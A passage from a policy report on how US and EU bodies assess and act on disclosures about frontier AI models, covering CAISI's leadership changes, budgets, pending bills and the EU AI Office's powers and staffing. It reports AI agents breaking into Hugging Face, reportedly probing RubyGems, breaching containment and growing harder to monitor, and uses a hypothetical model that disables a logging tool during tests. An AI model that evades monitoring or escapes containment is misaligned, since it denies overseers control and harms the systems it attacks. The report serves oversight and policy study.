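| When? | Within days of the models' release | Unknown, but before 2 December | 83 days after the breach |
| Who could understand it? | CAISI | The NSA and the NCSC | Security staff for the software flaw, the AI Safety Institute for the agent |
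| Who could act? | The commerce secretary, under pressure from the White House | The NSA for national security systems, NIST for civilian standards | Services Australia over its portal, nobody over OpenAI |
| What did they do? | Restricted foreign access, which took the models offline for 19 days | Sped up an existing migration | Repaired the portal, complained to OpenAI and planned a law |
| Did the action match the evidence? | Poorly for a jailbreak, though the testers' evidence is secret | Well in direction, but nobody outside can judge the urgency | Well for the flaw, slowly for the wider danger |

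Established expertise only partly explains how these cases turned out. The NSA has employed mathematicians for decades and responded sensibly to a mathematical finding. But CAISI also had the relevant expertise, and that expertise seems to have made little difference in June. The NSA's advantage was that its experts worked for the body giving the advice. In Australia, the agency that received the email had the expertise to repair a server but did not immediately involve people who understood AI agents.

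Whether officials had a remedy ready explains the cases better. They moved quickly and proportionately when they could patch a portal or bring forward a planned migration. In June they had no standard procedure for a model with a weak safeguard, so they used a tool designed to keep technology from foreigners. But which remedies are available depends partly on what officials choose. The administration already had a working relationship with Anthropic through CAISI, and it could have asked the company to repair the safeguards, as it had in many ordinary rounds of testing with less public pressure.

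A clear decision-maker helps only if that person also has to consult the experts. Lutnick had legal authority and used it within days, yet the June order matched the evidence least well of the three actions. The cryptography case also supports this point, because the NSA's advice to its own operators was clear, and confusion began when the warning reached the general public and the NSA, NIST, the White House and the companies were all potential spokesmen.

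Three cases cannot establish which of these conditions matters most. Three conditions, each present or absent, can combine in eight ways, and three cases cover at most three of them. The cases also differ in other ways. Administration officials reportedly disliked Anthropic, which might explain the severity of the June order better than any lack of procedure. The companies that found the cryptographic weaknesses wanted the government to act because their own systems were at risk, while OpenAI had reason to be embarrassed by the Medicare breach.

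Publicity also distorts the comparison. All three cases made headlines, but disclosures that lead to a quiet fix, such as those about the ChatGPT Agent flaws that CAISI found, usually do not. Australia's mistakes can be traced to the hour because its government released the emails, and the American agencies might look no better if they published theirs. A government could learn more by recording when each disclosure arrived, who assessed it, what they advised and what the decision-maker did. After a few dozen entries, an auditor with access to these records could compare the disclosures that led to action with those that did not.

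## Keeping expertise through political change: the US centre since 2023

An office can keep good records of past disclosures and still lose the people who can interpret them. Since 2023 the US centre has worked under two presidents and has had three names and at least four heads, one of whom served for four days, but its testing has continued throughout.

### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

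The Biden administration set up the AI Safety Institute within NIST in November 2023. Elizabeth Kelly, a former White House economic adviser, became its first director a few months later. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, as head of AI safety, according to NIST. In 2024 the institute drafted guidance on preventing the misuse of powerful models, tested unreleased models with its British counterpart and hosted the first meeting of an international network of similar bodies.

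President Trump took office in January 2025, and Kelly left in February. News organisations reported the same month that NIST was preparing to dismiss hundreds of recent hires. The government can dismiss new federal employees more easily during their probationary period, which usually lasts one or two years. Because the institute was so young, much of its staff was still in that period. It is unclear how many of them left.

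In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Stanciuc (2026) describes this as a shift of emphasis from safety to standards and innovation in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*.

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead CAISI, but he was out after four days. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reports that an official said the department had decided to go in a different direction. According to MeriTalk, the Washington Post reported that the White House had Burns removed after realising he had worked for Anthropic. The department presumably knew his employment history when it chose him, so this looks more like a White House veto than a change of mind at the department.

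His replacement was Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. Fall resigned after about three months, which the department confirmed to Axios on 20 July. In a letter to Lutnick, Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, asks why the White House "ousted" both men, although he also describes Fall as having resigned. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head of CAISI while continuing to run NIST. The centre still had no permanent head on 8 November, 111 days after the department confirmed Fall's departure.

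CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in its latest change of name, after President Trump decided to call AI "super intelligence". NIST's long-standing web page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), had its new title by 30 September 2026.

### How the mission changed

The change of June 2025 altered what the centre was for.

| Subject | AI Safety Institute, 2024 | CAISI, from June 2025 |
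|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Advance the science of AI safety and encourage its use | Act as industry's main contact in government for testing and joint research |
| Risks | Threats to national security, public safety and individual rights | "Demonstrable" risks, such as those in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons |
| Foreign models | No separate task | Assess rival countries' models, including for backdoors and malign influence |
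| Work abroad | Build a network of safety institutes | Oppose burdensome foreign regulation and promote American dominance of standards |

The autumn 2026 change was mostly in vocabulary. The current mission statement, published by NIST, keeps the 2025 tasks almost word for word and replaces "AI" with "SI".

A narrower mission can affect how officials treat a disclosure. In the hypothetical case of the disabled logging tool, the model did not attack anyone or help anyone build a weapon. An analyst at the AI Safety Institute could have investigated the incident as a question of AI safety, while one at CAISI would have had to argue that a model which evades monitoring is a demonstrable risk to national security. The words "such as" allow that argument, but a cautious manager could reject it.

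### The halt to publication

On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while they implemented Executive Order 14409. Testing inside government was to continue. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was one of the officials behind the directive. According to Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the directive came amid growing concern that advanced models could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons.

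The White House did not publicly confirm this reason. A spokeswoman told the Journal only that many agencies contributed to the president's AI agenda. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, so rivalry between agencies may also have been a factor.

Members of both parties objected. In a letter of 26 June, the Republican senator Budd asked Cairncross and the president's science adviser to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. Khanna wrote in August to ask why officials had blocked the reports, why the centre had removed documentation of its testing agreements, and whether it would test future Chinese models for propaganda and censorship.

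The centre has continued to publish some research, although an Associated Press story of 8 November, carried as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), says that it has stopped. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) appeared on 17 July, 38 days after the Journal's report, and NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) followed six days later. The centre has also released material on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model from August. Under its newest name, it has issued advice on handling incidents during training and testing, and draft guidance on measuring "uplift", how much AI improves people's ability to do something. The public can comment on the draft until 22 February 2027.

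The Kimi K3 assessment also shows that the centre could still work quickly. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released the model on 16 July, and the British and American testers published their results a week later, three days after the news of Fall's resignation. They tested the model on a simulated company network, where a complete attack took 32 steps. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, which the testers took as evidence that it could attack small, poorly defended networks autonomously once given initial access.

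All three model reports that followed the halt concern Chinese models and include American models only for comparison. Officials may have quietly lifted the ban, or they may never have intended it to cover foreign models. The reported reason for the ban would justify withholding some results on an unreleased American model, but it is much weaker for an open-weight model that anyone can download and test. Even before June, CAISI had published little about unreleased American models. The last full pre-release evaluations of such models on NIST's list appear to date from 2024.

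CAISI seems to have stopped publishing findings on censorship and Communist Party talking points in Chinese models. In its 2025 AI Action Plan, the administration told CAISI to test for both and to publish the results "as appropriate". Khanna cites press reports that the latest evaluations omit them. The plan's wording allows officials to withhold the results, but the omission is odd because the administration asked for the tests.

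### What the centre lost and what it kept

The centre's most visible losses were its leaders, but it has also lost other staff. The Associated Press mentions "departures" without giving a number. The public record has also shrunk. In May 2026 the Commerce Department removed the web section on the testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Transformer. The White House has not published the framework that now governs early access to models.

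Transformer's two sources said in July that the centre was still testing frontier models and doing research, as it had since its creation. Christiano, whom a Democratic commerce secretary appointed, was still head of AI safety more than two years later. The guidance series that the institute began under Biden has continued under Trump. The international network also survived, though its name no longer includes "AI Safety Institutes".

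The centre has also kept its relationships with OpenAI and Anthropic, which have worked with it under both presidents. OpenAI called for a stronger CAISI in the week before the reported halt. The centre has also made new agreements with OpenMined, a non-profit, and with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies. The second agreement lets CAISI help evaluate models before the government buys them.

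The centre therefore kept much of its ability to understand a disclosure but lost some of its ability to get anyone to act on one. Experienced analysts remember how the last model behaved, but they rely on the director to take their findings to meetings with cabinet members, whose trust takes time to earn. When Commerce restricted Anthropic's models in June, Fall had been director for less than two months.

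This division also leaves the centre vulnerable if a few senior testers leave. It could lose much of its knowledge of earlier models, and an acting director with a whole agency to run would have little time to hire replacements.

### A budget of about $10 million

Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the centre in fiscal 2026, the year that ended on 30 September, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The centre also received a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances technology projects at federal agencies. The Institute for Progress says the loan covers 2025 and 2026, so the centre had about $15 million for 2026.

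Press comparisons with Britain differ because only some count the loan. The UK institute's £66 million a year is worth roughly $88 million. Transformer includes the loan in the American budget and finds that the British have almost six times as much. The Associated Press leaves it out and finds that they have about eight times as much.

The much larger figures in budget documents include other NIST work. For fiscal 2027 the president requested $173 million for NIST's work on critical and emerging technologies. Only $27 million of that was for CAISI, made up of an $11 million base and $16 million for faster testing and more work on Chinese models. NIST's main research account, about $1.1 billion, pays for all six of its laboratories. Appeals to Congress can also treat NIST and CAISI together, as Members of the U.S. House (2026) did in a letter supporting both.

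The Institute for Progress estimates that a minimal centre would cost $26 million a year, while one able to do everything in the AI Action Plan would cost $84 million. The president's request would therefore pay for roughly the minimal version. The institute prepared these estimates to argue for more money, but it based them partly on staffing at comparable organisations.

The loan predates the change to CAISI and was meant to fund model evaluations and help agencies adopt AI safely. It gave the centre some money that did not depend on the new administration's first budget. When it runs out, the centre will lose a third of its 2026 funding unless Congress or the Commerce Department replaces the money.

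### Informal reporting to the White House

The Associated Press also wrote in its November story that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. It cited two former government officials who knew of the continuing conversations and spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre and instead pointed in its statement to the president's new Super Intelligence Force and a report on risks that he had commissioned.

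This evidence is thin because the sources no longer work in government, and the story does not identify the White House office or establish whether staff send it test results. But two people who knew of the discussions described the request, and the request fits the White House's involvement in Burns's removal and the halt to publication.

Critics quoted in the story fear that officials could soften or suppress the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others argue that being closer to the president could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money. That would be an improvement on June, when its findings seem to have had little effect.

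A direct line to the White House could speed up the centre's warnings but also expose them to political pressure. Suppose the centre finds that an American company's new model can help an amateur make a nerve agent. The president's advisers could know within the hour, but they could also ask for milder wording before anyone else saw the finding. If all this happened by telephone, a later investigator would have only the milder version. The centre could prevent this by sending its written assessment to the White House and the commerce secretary at the same time and keeping the original.

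### Damage or legitimate redirection

Some critics think the lack of continuity since 2025 has been damaging throughout. Khanna argues that unstable leadership leaves the government unable to assess rapidly improving Chinese models. The speed of the Kimi K3 assessment counts against the strongest form of that claim, but the centre still needs a leader who can take a good assessment to decision-makers.

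The administration's supporters can reply that elections are supposed to change what agencies do. A president may reasonably care more about Chinese competition and cyberattacks than about AI safety more broadly. This is a good defence of the 2025 change. Lutnick published a new mission, kept the technical work going and made clear to staff what he wanted. The administration later asked Congress to raise the centre's funding to $27 million, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to destroy it.

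The defence is weaker for the events of 2026. Removing a director because of their previous employer does not change policy, and it may discourage other specialists at the leading companies, where much of the relevant expertise is, from joining. No new policy required the department to delete its public description of the testing agreements. The restrictions on publication had a plausible security purpose, but officials could have published a short rule on which results would stay secret.

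The UK institute also had to adapt to new political leaders. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded it in 2023, Labour came to power in July 2024, and Andy Burnham was prime minister by November 2026. In February 2025 ministers changed "Safety" to "Security" in its name and gave more attention to crime and national security. Its director also changed several times. But it kept publishing research and had a much larger budget than the US centre, and several of its former leaders stayed in government in other roles.

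The UK institute kept its expertise through a change of government without a founding statute, so a law is not essential for continuity. But Labour had promised tougher AI rules and had little reason to weaken the institute it inherited. A hostile British government could do much more damage.

### Two bills to put the centre into law

Two proposals would write the US centre into statute. Republican congressman Jay Obernolte sponsors the House's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026). In June, he and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the longer Great American AI Act as a draft for comment. Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) reports that the draft would let the commerce secretary appoint the director. It would also authorise $100 million a year, according to FedScoop.

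| Question | AI Security and Innovation Act, as drafted in June 2026 | Draft Great American AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Where would the centre sit? | In NIST, with an optional study of moving it | In the Commerce Department but outside NIST |
| How much money would the bill authorise? | $20 million a year, 2027–2032 | $100 million a year, 2027–2029 |
| Who would appoint the director? | The commerce secretary, through NIST's director | The commerce secretary |
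| What new role would the centre have? | A place in White House discussions of AI policy | Licensing the organisations that audit AI models |
| How far has it got? | Through committee | Still a discussion draft in July 2026 |

The House Science Committee approved the shorter bill by 29 votes to 0 on 25 June, the latest action listed in AIP's science bill tracker, *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027, a member will have to reintroduce it. The longer draft has worse prospects. It would override many state AI laws for three years, a provision that most Democrats considered too broad, according to Transformer. Its sponsors have since tried to pass parts of it separately.

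Obernolte called the $20 million in the shorter bill "insufficient" and offered, then withdrew, an amendment to raise it to $100 million. According to Transformer, a House rule caps such bills at an amount set by the Appropriations Committee, which was then $20 million. Even that amount would not be guaranteed, because an authorisation only permits funding, which Congress must still appropriate each year.

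The shorter bill's most useful provision would require the White House to include the centre's director in any interagency process on AI policy. The director could also send assessments directly to the National Security Council. This formal access to the White House would be safer than an informal request to its staff. It is unclear whether the provision would have helped in June. According to Transformer, several people close to the president shaped the decision to restrict Anthropic's models, and the order did not go through a formal interagency review, so officials might still have left the director out. A duty to attach the centre's assessment to any such order would close this gap.

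The bill's confidentiality rules would encourage developers to be candid, but could also prevent the government from acting on what they disclose. The bill would exempt everything a developer gives the centre from freedom-of-information requests, and would bar any federal, state or local government from using that information to regulate the company's related activities. If a company's own file showed that a safeguard had failed, the Commerce Department might be unable to base an order on it. The bill also leaves unclear whether results from the centre's own tests count as information from the developer.

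Continuity would be limited too. The centre would close five years after the bill became law unless Congress renewed it. The director would have no fixed term, so a commerce secretary could dismiss another one after four days. Because the director could publish evaluations but would not have to, the replacement could stop publication again.

### Other ways to preserve expertise

A fixed term would give the centre's director only limited protection from dismissal. President Trump dismissed FBI director James Comey in the fourth year of a ten-year term. A term would make a dismissal more conspicuous, and Congress could also require the secretary to explain it in writing. A more practical protection for the centre would be a career deputy who runs the testing and stays when the director leaves.

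Career staff are the main reason the centre's work survived, but they have to stay long enough to pass on what they know. The shorter bill would let the Commerce Department hire up to 15 experts outside the usual rules and pay them as much as the vice president's salary. Obernolte proposed an amendment to remove the limit of 15, then withdrew it too. Multi-year funding would complement the higher pay, since a specialist considering a move from industry will want to know that the job will exist in two years. Congress can appropriate money that remains available for several years, which would protect the centre better than an authorisation.

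Some members of Congress have considered moving the centre from Commerce to another department. Supporters argue that Commerce exists to promote business, which can conflict with testing companies' products. The Energy Department has national security experience and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, while the Defense and State Departments know more about military use and diplomacy. But a move would disrupt the staff and might require new agreements with developers, some of whom may be less open with a military department. The UK institute has worked well inside a government that also wants to attract AI investment, so the centre's location seems less important than whether senior officials listen to it. The optional study in the shorter bill is a sensible first step.

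The centre can keep good written records at little cost and without a new law. For each model, it should record the exact test settings, anything strange that happened, the developer's explanation and whether the testers believed it. It should also keep records of failed tests, which rarely appear in published reports but can save a successor weeks of work.

Publication adds some protection, because a later administration cannot easily erase a report that thousands of people have downloaded. Confidential files need a different safeguard. Once a year, the centre could give a new analyst the file on an old model and ask them to repeat one test without speaking to the people who ran it. If the analyst cannot repeat the test, the centre should correct the file while those people still work there.

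## How the EU AI Office reviews providers of the most capable models

Unlike the US centre, the EU AI Office is part of an institution that can order a developer to change or withdraw a model. The institution has had that power only since August 2026, and the Office is still hiring people to use it. To sell its model in the EU, the developer in the logging example, whose model switched off a monitoring tool in 3 of 200 test runs, would have to send the Office several documents. The reviewer would have to make a different judgement about each one.

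### Notification, framework and model report

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations). The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. Companies plan their largest training runs well ahead, so the Office can hear about a model months before its release. The developer may argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite crossing the threshold, and a reviewer then has to decide whether the evidence supports that claim.

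Providers of these models must also evaluate them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity, according to the European Commission. Most leading developers have chosen to follow the Code of Practice to show that they comply. Its safety and security chapter calls for a company-wide framework and a report on each model.

The framework divides each risk into tiers. One tier might begin when a model can help a novice make a biological weapon. The developer sets out the safeguards it will apply at each tier, says who is responsible for them, and estimates when its models will reach the next tier. A vague tier is of little use because the developer can always decide that its model falls short of it. For example, a tier might begin when a model gives "substantial" help, without defining "substantial".

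The model report describes what the model can do, which safeguards it has and how the developer tested it. It also includes any reports by outside evaluators, the developer's reasons for accepting the remaining risk, and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold.

| Document | When the Office gets it | What a reviewer must judge |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | Within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that the model will cross it | Is the computing figure right, and does any claim of low risk hold up? |
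| Safety and security framework | Within five business days of the developer's confirming it | Could a tester tell when a model has reached a tier, and would that change what the company does? |
| Model report | By release, or up to 15 business days later if the developer sends an interim report | Do the test results support the reasons for accepting the risk? |
| Serious incident report | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Is the explanation true, and could other models do the same? |

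The Office does not approve models before release, and the Code lets a developer deliver the model report on release day. A reviewer may therefore first read the report after customers have started using the model. British testers, who have no legal powers, have often seen models before release.

The Code also requires at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. In the logging example, five transcripts out of 200 would have only a 7% chance of including any of the three strange runs. The Office can ask for more samples, but a reviewer has to notice the sentence about faulty test software and decide it is worth asking about.

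### From a question to an order

A reviewer who doubts the developer's explanation would probably start with an informal question. If the answer is unconvincing, the Office can open a structured dialogue. According to the European Commission's summary, Article 91 allows this before a formal request for information, and Christoph notes that the Office can also open a dialogue before demanding access to a model or requesting a change. The developer might use the dialogue to show its internal logs and propose a fix.

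A formal request would oblige the developer to send all 200 transcripts and any evidence it has of a software fault. If these didn't settle the matter, the Office could evaluate the model itself by running the same tasks with a fast logging tool and a slow one. If the evaluation raised a serious concern, the Commission could require the developer to reduce the risk.

The detailed rules for evaluations and fines took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. According to the recitals on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, opening proceedings for a fine does not limit the Commission's power to investigate. A legal dispute about past conduct therefore need not stop officials from examining a model still in use.

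The Office has been preparing for evaluations for some time. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* summarises a workshop the Office held on how qualified and independent outside testers must be. The Commission's *Call for participants* asked experts about "embedded" evaluations, presumably ones in which outsiders work inside a developer. By early December 2026, the Office had not announced an evaluation of its own under the new powers.

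Developers that signed the Code can expect more trust from the Commission. Those that did not will get more requests and have to explain themselves in more detail, according to Christoph. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed, and Meta did not. Whether or not a company signed, most of the file consists of its own statements. In an open letter, The Future Society, CeSIA, Pour Demain and others ask the EU to build the capacity to verify those statements, such as those about the computing power a developer used and its evaluation results (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

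### How many people do this work

The AI Office had 145 staff in six teams in July 2026, according to a Commission official cited in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The AI safety team had 38 people, and the regulation and compliance team 34. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, had earlier given the European Parliament slightly different figures, according to *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández).

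| When | Whole office | Staff who supervise developers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | More than 125, with 35 more planned by the end of the year | Not given | Transformer |
| Before August 2026 | More than 140 | Over 40 in AI safety | Virkkunen, in Pisonero Hernández |
| July 2026 | 145 | 38 in AI safety, 34 in regulation and compliance | Commission official, in Soares |
| July 2026 | Not given | About 35 "on enforcement" | SaferAI, in Soares |

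The estimate from SaferAI, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter oversight, is almost the same as the size of the compliance team, so it probably leaves out the safety team. If so, it is too low, because the Office needs people who understand a developer's tests in order to question them. Adding the two teams gives 72, which is probably too high, since the compliance team also works on parts of the Act unrelated to frontier models. The drop in the safety team from over 40 to 38 could mean that a few people left, or that the Commission counted vacancies or people on loan differently.

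The Office has also grown more slowly than it intended. The 2025 plan implied about 160 staff by the end of that year, but seven months later it was still 15 short.

The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget. It wants them for "new enforcement tasks", many of which concern finished products, so the two supervisory teams are unlikely to get all 38. If they did, they would have 110 people.

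#### Added duties under the AI Omnibus

The AI Omnibus, a set of amendments to the AI Act that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, makes the Office the supervisor of many AI systems as well as models. The Office supervises systems whose provider also made the underlying model, such as ChatGPT, and systems built into very large online platforms or search engines. According to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the Office now enforces the bans on harmful practices and the labelling rules for these systems. National authorities handle most other systems.

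This could also bring the Office a different kind of work, handling large numbers of complaints. Anyone can use its new complaint tool to report a system it supervises, and a product with hundreds of millions of users can attract many complaints. Whistleblowers and companies that build on someone else's model have separate channels. The most important message the Office receives in a year might come from a whistleblower at a frontier developer, and staff would have to find it among complaints about missing labels.

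Investigations of these systems also need their own procedure. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes an October draft that closely resembles the procedure for models, including its time limits for fines and rules on access to the Commission's file. The same lawyers could probably run both kinds of investigation, but they would have less time for each.

#### The Scientific Panel

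The Office can also draw on a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, whom the Commission appointed in June 2026. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel. Its members can warn the Office about systemic risks and help it frame questions. The panel contributed some of the questions the Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic in the autumn.

The panel's 60 experts have other jobs, so they add much less capacity than 60 employees would. If each gave two days a month, an invented but plausible figure, the panel would do about as much work as six or seven full-time staff. The panel is also new, and at its meeting on 23 November it was still deciding what to work on first in areas such as cyber risk and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. It is probably most useful for its range of expertise, because no team of 38 can include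 a leading specialist in every danger.

### Why hiring is slow

The salaries the AI Office has advertised are good by European standards but far below what leading developers pay. The UK institute can add its special allowance to salaries, but the EU's pay scales leave the Office little room to compete for staff. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, told Transformer that the scales are too rigid to do much to attract people from industry.

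Recruitment takes several months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. The search for a lead scientific adviser took far longer. Applications closed in December 2024, and the Commission announced in August 2026 that it had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist.

Commission staff must also be EU citizens, which rules out most of the world's AI researchers, including British ones. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface said that the European pool is very small and that its members often move to the United States or prefer cities such as London and Paris to Brussels. There is also pressure to balance the 27 nationalities. Baneth doubted that any formal rule requires this and thought it was more likely an unstated political wish. If so, the Commission could relax it for a few technical posts without changing the law, which would be much easier than changing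 the pay scales.

Despite these obstacles, by autumn 2025 the safety unit had hired the researcher Jan Brauner from Oxford and RAND, Simon Möller from Google, and Friederike Grosse-Holz from the UK institute. But at least two people had left the Office for the UK institute that year. Money may be part of the reason. Transformer cites a budget of €46.5 million for the Office, against £100 million for the UK institute when it began, though the two sums may cover different periods.

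### How many reviewers would be enough

The think tank Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, argued in December 2024 that the compliance and safety units alone needed at least 200. The two teams have 72 people, less than half of either number.

Christoph reports that Pour Demain found the planned staff and budget inadequate for the work ahead, but does not say what workload the figure of 160 is based on. Transformer does not explain how Voss arrived at the other figure. Voss proposed it before the Code of Practice existed, so it cannot be based on experience of reviewing model reports. The two estimates also measure different things, because Voss's includes compliance staff who work on other parts of the Act.

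A rough calculation shows what such a number depends on. It assumes that, in a year, 12 developers each release four systemic-risk models or major updates and each employee works 44 weeks. All the figures in the table are invented.

| Task | Assumption | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|
| Review model reports, including follow-up questions | 48 reports, six people for four weeks each | 26 |
| Evaluate models | 6 models, eight people for ten weeks each | 11 |
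| Run formal investigations | 3 at a time, eight people each | 24 |
| Check the basic duties of other providers | A permanent team | 10 |
| Total | | 71 |

If the Office evaluated all 48 models instead of six, it would need 87 people for evaluations and 147 in total. Different assumptions would change the totals, but testing would still account for most of the difference. The Office might manage with roughly its current staff if it read reports and tested a few models. Pour Demain's figure makes more sense if the Office checked nearly every developer's claims itself, which is close to the open letter's proposal.

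Outside testers could do some of those evaluations, so not all of the extra people would have to be EU employees. That would ease the citizenship problem, but someone in the Office would still have to choose the testers and judge their work.

### The first formal requests

The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Developers of the most advanced models received questions on safety, and more than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. Virkkunen said the copyright requests went to companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

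The safety questions covered how developers stop people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor a model's use after release. According to Constantin, Virkkunen told the Scientific Panel in October that one question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. Providers of systemic-risk models also had to answer questions on their Article 55 duties, such as risk assessment and incident reporting.

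In August, Commissioner Virkkunen did not name the recipients, but she said some developers had received no request because the Office was already in close dialogue with them. In October she confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received binding requests, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). It is still unclear whether the two American companies were in the August group.

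The Act requires the Commission to set a deadline in each request, but neither Euractiv nor Inside IT reports the deadlines. Without them, outsiders cannot tell whether a company answered late or the Office has been slow to read the answers.

The documents were titled "Simple request for information". Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, considers the title misleading because the requests were not simple to answer. However, "simple" has a technical meaning in other EU laws. Under competition law and the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, the Commission can fine a company for giving a misleading answer to a simple request but not for failing to answer. To penalize a company for not answering, it must first adopt a formal decision that demands the information.

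The AI Act does not clearly make this distinction. Article 91 requires the Commission to warn in its request of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, which resembles the older rules. But Article 101 also allows a fine if a provider "failed to comply with a request". Euractiv reports that the Commission would send a second request if a provider did not reply, and could fine it only after that. The Commission therefore seems to be following its practice in competition law, but the wording of Article 101 might allow it to impose a fine sooner, so a company that ignored the first request to gain a few weeks would be taking a legal risk.

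Most of the August questions were about procedures, so a developer could answer them with a well-written policy. They were a sensible way to build a file on each company and compare companies. The questions that followed the summer's incidents were about facts that officials could check.

### The agent incidents

By the end of July, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed the break-ins at Hugging Face and three other organisations. On 31 July, two days before the new powers began, senior Commission officials said developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026).

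On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told developers to "get their house in order" and pointed out that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents.

#### RubyGems and the reporting threshold

On the same day, independent security researchers reported another incident. They said that in May OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software packages, and had tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the site for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it could not confirm the attempted attack.

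According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not filed a formal report. OpenAI had formally reported the Hugging Face breach, but not a third case, in which its agents used a German-language website as an improvised discussion forum.

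OpenAI may not have broken the law. Providers must report "serious incidents" without undue delay, and the Act defines such incidents mainly by their results, such as death, serious damage to health or property, or disruption of critical infrastructure. The Code of Practice adds serious cybersecurity breaches, which signatories must report within five days. A failed attempt to exploit a flaw, if it happened, doesn't fit either definition well. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI reads the duty fairly narrowly.

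That reading leaves the Office uninformed about near misses, which Kolt and colleagues wanted governments to see. An agent that looks for a way into a software registry and fails may have the same fault as one that succeeds two months later. If the AI Office had received a report on RubyGems in May, it could have asked OpenAI how it was containing its agents, before those agents reached Hugging Face in July. But the Office could not compel an answer until August, and OpenAI may not have known in May what its agents were doing.

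In the autumn the Office got around the threshold by asking OpenAI and Anthropic about all instances in which their models had breached containment, whether these affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessments and security. A company has to answer that question even about incidents it considers minor. According to Uuk, the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Other offices with a right to information could copy this by sending every developer the same question twice a year and comparing the answers with what security researchers have found.

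OpenAI announced its own framework for reporting incidents faster in mid-September. The framework may well help, but the company still decides what counts as an incident, so the Office has reason to keep asking it for information.

#### The position in December

By 6 December the Commission had opened no formal proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic. A spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Two days earlier, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could begin in December or slip to January. Its sources said the incidents might count as failures of risk assessment during internal research. That theory would have to overcome the exclusions for research and testing, and a court may eventually have to decide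 whether it does.

Four months without a formal case is not unusually slow for the Commission. The Digital Services Act's duties for the largest platforms began in August 2023, and the Commission opened proceedings against X within months but fined nobody in the first year, as Christoph recounts. The team that enforced that law was also larger and had years of experience with competition cases. But AI models change faster than social networks. An investigation that opens in January and lasts two years will end long after the models involved are out of use, so it will mainly affect how developers run later tests.

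### A few leading developers or all of them

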